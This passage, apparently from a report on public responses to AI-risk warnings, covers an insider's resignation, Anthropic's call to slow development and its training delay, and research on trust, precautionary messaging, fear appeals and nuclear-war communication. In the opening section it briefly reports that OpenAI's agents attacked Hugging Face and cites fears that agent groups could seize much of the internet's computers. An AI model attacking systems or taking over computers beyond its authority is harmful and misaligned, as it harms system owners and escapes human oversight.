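The number of informed colleagues who agree matters more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly supported Coxon. He gave his own estimate of the danger and admitted, though an employee gains little by saying so, that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

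The news spread widely, but some of the coverage was imprecise. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached 100 million people, while Mint reported more than 125 million views. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Fortune's headline also said that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

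Amodei published his own warning the following weekend. In the 2023 debate about a pause, he had seen little point in stopping, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

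Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, also supported Amodei. He thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could delay releases. Such delays would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

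### Advertising or a bid for favourable rules

Reactions to the essay ranged from dismissing it as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch to finding it far too weak, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Karpf, who studies political communication, accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning that competition and was about to sell shares. In a shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also criticised the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks obey supervisors because the government can punish them.

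Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes it easier for companies to agree, but it also suits whichever company is ahead. Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

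The suspicion that AI companies want weak rules is older than the essay. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that companies might support a mild federal law to block stricter state laws. They compared this to facial recognition, where several technology companies endorsed regulation in 2019 as demands for bans grew. Washington state then passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that made audits optional. They also noted that AI companies had called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023, but OpenAI later proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary.

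Amodei's second essay, in November, fits this explanation less well. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law. A company looking for legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The rules could still favour Anthropic over smaller competitors, but his proposal was not the weak national standard that Brennan and colleagues had feared.

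### How far the companies have stopped

Developers give better evidence that their warnings are sincere by making a sacrifice than by writing an essay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough.

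| | Biologists, 1974–76 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they stopped | Two kinds of experiment in many laboratories | Pretraining of one model |
| For how long | About seven months, and longer for the riskiest work | At least six weeks |
| Who decided when to resume | Scientists at Asilomar, then the NIH | Anthropic |
| Who could punish a breach | Nobody at first, then the NIH | Nobody, because the delay was voluntary |

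Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less impressive given an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take about six months, or seven and a half with the delay, which is still much faster than before.

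The company also took less visible steps. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' abilities to safety and alignment, and fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for research into the next one's capabilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, possibly 60 to 90 days. One reason could be that a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

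Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market launch on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Common Dreams says that Amodei published the essay that night, so most or all of the rise may have come before investors read it. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on a September poll, Altman said safety was the reason. OpenAI may also have had reasons he did not mention.

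The two cases differ most in outside control. The biologists had to follow the NIH guidelines to get NIH funding. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in, and a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is more worried than Amodei, argues that evaluators have not been given as much access as employees because the companies want to protect trade secrets (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, which would be much closer to what the biologists accepted, but until such a law exists, Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

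The biologists had an easier decision than AI companies do. The risky experiments were a small part of their field, and they could continue with the rest. A few months' delay also didn't threaten the survival of their laboratories, whereas an AI company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to competitors.

### Why they continue

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the company's most detailed justification for continuing. He expects AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, and he fears that authoritarian states would build it first if democratic countries stopped. He also denies that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, so it is better to have them among the leaders.

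He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, for example, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Coxon rejects this reasoning. He said Anthropic's staff believed that they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all believe it, none slows down. Amodei's best reply is that coordination would solve this problem, which is why he asks for laws as well as voluntary steps.

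Amodei and Mowshowitz would still disagree about safety even if everyone coordinated. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to believe that Anthropic can build it safely, or that it would notice in time if it couldn't. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's case depends on China and how much on the benefits he expects. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have already proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

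### What the public makes of the warnings

*ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that about half of the Americans polled for Politico thought the heads of AI companies sincerely believed their warnings about the destruction of humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Researchers surveyed 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll can't show whether the warnings made anyone more worried, because Politico had no matching survey from before them.

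The available comparisons over time are not much better. The three-point rise in Reuters/Ipsos's measure of negative views between August and September could easily be chance. The rise around the 2023 warnings was much larger. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But in those months millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released a much stronger model, and campaigners published a widely reported call for a pause. The surveys can't show how much of the 14-point rise, if any, the one-sentence statement caused.

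A poll already under way when Coxon resigned would be more useful. People interviewed the day before and the day after would have seen much the same news except for his resignation, so a clear difference in their answers would probably be due to it. The Politico and Reuters/Ipsos polls began too late for this comparison.

Experiments on AI warnings have not isolated the effect of a warning coming from an insider. The Doomsday group in Hou and colleagues' study read an article about Hinton leaving Google alongside two other alarming texts. The argument from expert opinion in AI Impacts' polls relied on experts as a group, many of whom had nothing to lose by speaking. To measure the effect of speaking against one's interest, researchers would have to give readers the same warning attributed to different speakers, such as an executive, an employee who had resigned and an unpaid campaigner.

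People can also believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it, and few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In an August survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, 75% did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, compared with about 70% for Altman and 65% for Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft (TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*). Amodei's years of warnings about AI had evidently not made him more trusted than his peers. Some respondents may have barely known who he was, and the survey came before his September essay and the training delay.

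People can take developers' warnings seriously and conclude that someone else should be in charge. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Most wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. In the August survey of young Americans, 40% wanted the federal government to write the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% thought AI should not be regulated.

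## Reassurance and precautionary advice

Many Americans want the government or independent experts to write the rules for AI, but such rules might not make them less afraid. Companies and officials can try to calm people by telling them that they are safe, or by describing the precautions taken to protect them. Researchers have tested messages about precautions mainly in studies about mobile phones, and found little sign that these messages calm people.

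### Trust is easier to lose than to gain

People who can't check a danger for themselves have to rely on whoever manages it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that disputes over risk come more from distrust of these managers than from public ignorance. He also described an "asymmetry principle", by which managers lose trust faster than they gain it.

Slovic asked 103 students to imagine 45 news items about a nuclear plant near their home and to rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as the cover-up of a safety problem, reduced trust sharply, while a year with no reported problems hardly raised it. The only item that raised trust substantially was one in which a board of local citizens and environmentalists received legal power to shut the plant down.

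One reason for the asymmetry is that bad news is usually a definite event, whereas safety means many days on which nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Someone who distrusts a company may also avoid the contact that could change her mind.

It can be reasonable to change one's mind more after an accident than after a year without one. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year and a badly run one has a 5% chance. An accident multiplies the odds that the plant is badly run by 5. A year without an accident divides those odds by only 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04, so it takes about 39 such years to cancel out one accident.

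However, bad news damages some people's trust more than others'. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's responses depended on their existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. People may discount a report about a company, good or bad, if it conflicts with their existing view of that company.

### Mobile phones

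Around 2000, many Europeans worried about the radio waves from mobile phones and their masts. Scientists had not established any harm but couldn't rule it out, so some governments recommended precautions, partly to calm the public. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested whether precautions were likely to have that effect.

In October 2003, 246 people, mostly students, at the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for such radiation. Everyone read that there was a debate about the risks and that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. Three of the four randomly assigned groups also read about a precaution:

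- the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible
- demands by many local communities to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals
- Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter where people spend a lot of time.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. All three groups that had read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that hadn't, although the difference for the commission's advice narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Before reading the texts, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including smoking and crime, so they were probably alike at the start.

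A second experiment, with 84 people, used a different precaution, the demand that residents have a say in where masts go. People who read about it did not feel significantly more or less threatened, but they had less trust in the protection of public health.

Wiedemann and Schütz concluded that people take precautions as a sign that the danger is real. This inference can be sensible. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that phones are harmful, and that officials would recommend precautions 90% of the time if phones were harmful and 30% of the time if they weren't. The officials' advice then triples her odds, raising her estimate to 25%. She will end up less afraid only if she also believes the precautions prevent more than 60% of the harm, because a 25% chance of suffering 40% of the harm is equivalent to a 10% chance of suffering all of it.

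But the texts may have alarmed people for other reasons. An Austrian who read about the Swiss limits could reasonably conclude that her own country protected her less. The text about local communities described other people's worries, not a measure anyone had taken. Since every participant had read the commission's reassuring opinion, the experiment can't show whether that opinion calmed anybody.

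Oddly, a sentence saying that some scientists doubted that current protection was sufficient had no measurable effect. Scientific uncertainty is the usual reason for taking precautions, so people reasoning carefully about the evidence should have responded to it.

### The British leaflets

In 2000, the British government issued a leaflet advising people to keep mobile phone calls short, discourage under-16s from making non-essential calls, and consider how much energy the body absorbs from each handset. A later edition from the Department of Health explained that young people's bodies and nervous systems are still developing. That is a good reason for caution, but it could easily worry a parent who had not thought about it before.

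*Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* (Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 1,742 people across the country. Only 15% had come across the department's leaflet about mobile phones, and people who knew of it were generally more concerned than those who didn't. The survey can't show that the leaflet caused the concern, because worried people may be more likely to pick one up.

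In a follow-up study, *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues recruited 173 people through adverts in late 2005. For each piece of advice, between 50% and 60% said it increased their concern. But the study had no comparison group that received no advice, and people are poor judges of how much a message has changed them. Those who said the advice had increased their concern were only slightly more worried about phones than the others, and the difference could be due to chance.

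Trust in the government mattered more, and people who trusted it to manage the risks of phones worried much less about those risks (a correlation of −0.60). In the focus groups reported in *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006), participants thought the government was unlikely to be cautious. Someone who believes this may conclude that the government would take precautions only against a serious danger.

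The follow-up also found that people generally valued precaution in principle, but that this was unrelated to whether the advice reassured them. Strong support for a safety measure in a poll therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the measure would make people less afraid.

### Later tests

Later experiments gave weaker results. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) repeated the test with 639 people at two Swiss universities and again found more concern and no gain in trust. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) tested 3,902 students in nine countries. Precautions raised perceived risk in only some comparisons, and the effects were smaller than before, but there was still no evidence that precautions lowered concern.

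Some of the increase may have had little to do with precautions. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* mentions a study in which people tended to see more risk after reading any brochure on the subject, even one about technical matters. This is consistent with the social amplification of risk.

The newest test, reported in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), used much broader samples, surveying 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece in spring 2024. One group read basic information, including that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits. Another also read how to reduce exposure from their own phone, and a third read an additional explanation of how precaution against a possible risk differs from prevention of a known one.

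| Average on a scale from 1 to 7 | Basic text | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about radiation from phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if people take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if people take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

The only significant effect of the advice alone was to make phones seem more dangerous for people who take no precautions. Worry and trust did not change significantly, although a sample of this size can't rule out a rise in worry of up to about 0.3 points. Readers seem to have concluded that phones were riskier than they had thought, but not for people who followed the advice.

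The explanation was meant to make the advice seem less contradictory, but people who read it were significantly more worried than those who read only the basic text. In an earlier study, *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) made the wording of precautionary messages more consistent and explained why the precautions worked, but concluded that such changes could hardly reduce perceived risk.

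*Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with 1,448 other participants from the same two countries, found that precautionary advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany. The researchers suggest that the effects were small because the advice concerned things people could do themselves. The precautions in the 2005 experiments were mostly for the authorities to take. This explanation is plausible, but it is unproven because the participants also differed and most people had used mobile phones for many years by 2024.

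Differences between the countries were far larger than the effect of any text. In the 2026 study, Greeks rated their worry at 4.30 on average and Germans at 2.55, even though Greece has stricter exposure limits. The limits may have alarmed people, or politicians may have tightened them because people were already alarmed.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Averages like these can hide people moving in opposite directions, as shown by an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The study appeared in a journal in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*.

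About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one about possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks are much greater) to 4 (the benefits are much greater).

Kahan and colleagues also measured two aspects of people's worldviews. Hierarchical people are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, while egalitarians resent them. Individualists dislike restrictions on markets and private choices, while communitarians are more suspicious of business and the pursuit of self-interest.

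| Average rating | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average barely changed, but hierarchical individualists became more favourable and both groups of communitarians became less favourable. Kahan and colleagues argue that people more readily believe something is safe if they approve of it. An individualist who accepts that a technology is dangerous also has to accept a reason to restrict an industry.

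These differences are small. A change of 0.16 is about 5% of the scale's range, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. People with less favourable views were also not necessarily afraid. Most groups still thought, on average, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The result nevertheless counts against the deficit model, which surveys on nanotechnology had seemed to support. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the familiar group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology can't explain that. A third factor, such as an individualistic outlook, probably made them both more interested in new technology and less worried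 about risks in general.

An experiment that gave people only two paragraphs of information cannot show that knowledge never reduces concern, and the Norwegians who spent five hours discussing AI became more favourable towards it on average. Kahan and colleagues thought that people with different values might agree more if communicators presented the facts in ways that threatened neither side. Democrats already tend to be more worried about AI than Republicans, and a balanced briefing could widen that gap without changing the national average.

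### Mad cow disease

In 1986, scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease, in British cattle. For most of the next decade, ministers and officials reassured the public that beef was safe. In 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, causing a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is also fatal.

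The BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk to humans was remote and had worried too much about an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the "campaign of reassurance" a mistake and said the public had felt betrayed when it learned the truth. In Parliament, a minister quoted the inquiry's judgement that confidence in government statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE" (Hansard, 2000).

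Officials also wanted to protect beef exports, and the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* describes their approach as a policy of "sedation". The BSE inquiry judged that they had given people the impression that BSE could not pass to humans. It called this impression a significant reason why people later felt betrayed, in a passage quoted by the separate Infected Blood Inquiry.

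One of the statements that misled people was about beef rather than BSE itself. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, called beef safe without explaining why he thought so, and the Telegraph reported that the inquiry criticised him for this. He considered it safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts of the cow that might be infective. If he had said this, some people would have inferred that there was a danger, as the Austrian students did with mobile phones. But they would have known what their safety depended on, and journalists could have asked whether slaughterhouses were removing those parts properly.

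The silence may have weakened the precautions. The inquiry found that officials had not told the people who had to carry out and enforce the protective measures about the possible risk to humans. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks the meat is harmless has less reason to be careful.

The inquiry's conclusion about trust was a judgement based on documents and testimony, so it doesn't show how far trust fell or how much of the fall BSE caused. The suspicion around GM Nation? seven years later had other causes too. But the case shows that an official can be honest about his beliefs and still mislead people about how certain he is. The Independent reported two of the inquiry's lessons, that "uncertainty can justify action" and that advisers should not water down their assessment of a risk to avoid public alarm.

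### Assurances about AI

The British research foundation Nesta is more hopeful about explaining precautions. Its *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that in Nesta's deliberative research, people adjusted their level of concern when they learned what an organisation had done about a risk. It adds that people would probably notice empty claims. The context suggests that concern fell, but Nesta gives no figures. Nesta also promotes its own process for having members of the public assess AI tools.

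Knowing the details of how AI will be used may make people more favourable to it. In Nesta's deliberative research, 83% of participants felt positive about social workers using Magic Notes, an AI tool that takes notes and writes reports. In Nesta's poll of 2,050 British adults in November 2025, only 29% supported using AI in social care, while 34% opposed it. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of deliberation, because the questions differed and note-taking is among the less worrying uses of AI in social care. Only 23% of adults in the poll expected public sector organisations to use AI responsibly, so participants in the deliberative research probably didn't start with much trust.

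Nesta's claim is compatible with the mobile phone results. Nesta's participants studied a particular tool, while most people in the phone experiments read only a few sentences. Nesta's participants may also have already had worries about AI that the safeguards addressed. In Nesta's poll, 41% leaned towards the view that AI was dangerous or unproven and should not be used in the public sector. Someone who has never thought about a danger may first become aware of it by hearing about a safeguard.

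The evidence for this last explanation is mixed. In some of the phone studies, precautions raised perceived risk only among people who were not generally anxious. But Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether precautionary advice had more effect on people who cared little about the subject, and found that it didn't.

Most Americans already tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and human survival, so a safety announcement would probably alert few of them to the danger for the first time, but it could change how large they think the danger is. Anthropic's statement that it had fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses describes a specific measure, but it also reveals that those weaknesses had existed. A training delay is similarly ambiguous, because a company that needs more time for safety work was evidently not ready to continue.

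General assurances avoid this problem but give people little reason to believe them. A company that wants customers would say its systems were safe whether or not they were. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings could even increase worry among people who distrust him. If a system causes serious harm, people will remember the assurance, as they did with beef.

The White House accord of September 2026 recommends outside checks on AI companies, which is more specific than a promise to be careful, but it has no legal force. The only item that clearly raised trust among Slovic's students was a board with the power to close the plant, and the accord gives no one a comparable power over an AI company. Few Americans trust the leaders of these companies, so a commitment that depends on their goodwill is also less likely to reassure the public.

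Polls can't yet show whether the accord calmed anyone, because the September and October surveys asked different questions. Quinnipiac's poll found strong support for independent safety standards, but people who support precautions may not be reassured by them. The British respondents who valued precaution in principle were no more likely than others to find the advice about phones reassuring.

An experiment could use the design Wiedemann and Schütz used for phones. One group would read only that companies consider their systems safe. A second would also read about the accord, and a third would read instead about a law that lets inspectors stop the release of a dangerous model. A fourth would read nothing, to show whether the companies' assurance has any effect by itself.

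For now, the case for specific measures over general assurances rests more on building trust than on calming people. Switzerland's phone limits were specific, official and easy to check, yet Austrians who read about them felt more threatened. A measure seems more likely to reassure people if it protects them personally, is already in place, and can be inspected and enforced by someone they trust. Even then, it may worry some people more at first. Unlike Sir Donald's statement about beef, a developer's explanation of what its safeguards depend on gives outsiders a chance to find a fault before it causes harm.

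## From worry to action, avoidance or distress

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but AI barely affected how they voted in November 2026. Researchers who study health campaigns have long tried to explain why some frightened people act and others avoid thinking about the danger. Their main answer is that people act when they believe they can do something about it.

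### Fear and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to a fear appeal. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, she drew on earlier theories, some of which had focused on how people reason about a threat, and gave fear a larger role again.

In Witte's model, a reader first judges the threat by considering how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out.

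A frightened reader who believes in the action tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. One who doesn't believe in it tries to control her fear instead, and may avoid the subject, decide that the risk is exaggerated, or reject the message as manipulation. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes these two responses as danger control and fear control.

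| What the reader judges | A warning about flu | A warning about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Usually a week in bed, sometimes death | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, in any winter | Yes, if it happens to anyone |
| Would the recommended action work? | A vaccine lowers her own risk | One signature or vote hardly changes the risk |
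| Could I do it? | Yes | Yes |

Campaigners against superintelligence can easily give people something to do, but convincing them that it will work is much harder. Suppose Maria, the invented bookkeeper, thinks a million more signatures would raise the chance of a treaty by five percentage points. On average, her own signature raises that chance by 1 in 20 million. She might sign anyway because it takes only a minute, or because she thinks of herself as part of a group that could succeed.

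Fear control also makes concern harder to measure. Someone who has talked herself out of a frightening idea may tell a pollster that she is not concerned, just as someone who never found the idea convincing would.

### What experiments on fear appeals found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these ideas, a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. It compared people who received a frightening message with those who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

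The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. This supports a weak version of Witte's model, in which efficacy makes a fear appeal work better, but not the strong version, in which a fear appeal without efficacy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

They also found that messages worked better when they recommended doing something once (0.43) than when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). This is encouraging for campaigns that ask people to sign a petition, since signing is a one-time action. But in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Campaigners who already predict that AI will kill everyone may therefore gain little by describing this more vividly.

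These averages may not apply to superintelligence. Of the 248 samples, 202 received messages about health, where people can usually protect themselves. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a poster already knows that quitting would help, even without being told. Reading a message without an efficacy statement is therefore different from facing a threat one feels powerless against. Also, 145 of the samples consisted of university students, and in nearly 80% of the samples, participants answered on the day they received the message.

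Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some argue that these appeals provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. Behaviour is harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its participants were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after a frightening message.

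### Nuclear war and *The Day After*

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to superintelligence than smoking is, because no individual can prevent it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how Americans responded to the threat. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. By the 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet Americans seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most did nothing to bring one about, not even sign a petition.

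Fiske compared the typical citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and carried on with her normal life. Fiske thought citizens carry on partly because they doubt they can influence politics. She also pointed out that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, whatever the issue. Inaction is therefore weak evidence that a threat has frightened people into avoidance.

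On 20 November 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a drama on the television network ABC about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) write in *Before and after the day after* that many people expected it to change public attitudes significantly. They telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening, and called the results "unexpected" in their title. Reports of other polls at the time also gave the impression that the film had done little to change views on government policy.

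Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought those polls had missed the film's main effects by concentrating on policy. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and had less desire to survive one. They felt more passive about it and had less faith that their own actions could help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

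Witte's model does not easily explain that combination, since it predicts that people who lose faith in their own efficacy will turn to avoidance. Perhaps the film discouraged some people and motivated others, which an average would hide. Planning to act also takes less effort than acting, and Schofield and Pavelchak measured only what people planned to do.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the film caused. Many of the effects appeared in people who hadn't watched it, and Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity around the broadcast. Other news may have contributed too. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American nuclear missiles, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks.

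Views on policy may have barely changed because most Americans already supported a freeze and had described nuclear war in similarly horrific terms since the 1950s. Viewers who already expected a nuclear war to kill them would have learned little from the film. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, adds that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared.

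### Eighteen messages about AI

Campaigners on AI disagree about whether to talk about extinction at all. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that warnings about extinction had failed to produce a mass movement and probably never would. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take the risk of extinction seriously and want governments to reduce it, so they disagree with more outspoken campaigners mainly about tactics.

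To test their view, they wrote 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed these to 1,063 Americans from online panels. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which made them most want to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which least. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

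This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything important, but it does not measure how well any of them work. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than as worst, so some messages must score below zero even if all are effective. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would never sign one.

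The popularity of AI Impacts' dummy argument about music suggests that people may also be poor judges of what would move them. Participants in the Seismic test had no chance to sign or send anything, so the test shows which messages they preferred, not whether those messages affected their behaviour.

The results are also a little less one-sided than the paper's summary, which calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". It ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people don't seem to dismiss every large-scale danger. Jobs may be a less promising theme than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to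 them to retrain.

### Three reasons extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor performance of extinction messages.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging more firmly to their existing worldview. This could explain why someone would reject a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after reading only the title. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory and found support for none. When people answered on the day they saw the message, messages that mentioned death had a smaller average effect than the others (0.16 against 0.34), but they still moved people in the intended direction, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi's readers also rated catastrophe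 as more likely after reading headlines about it, rather than dismissing it.

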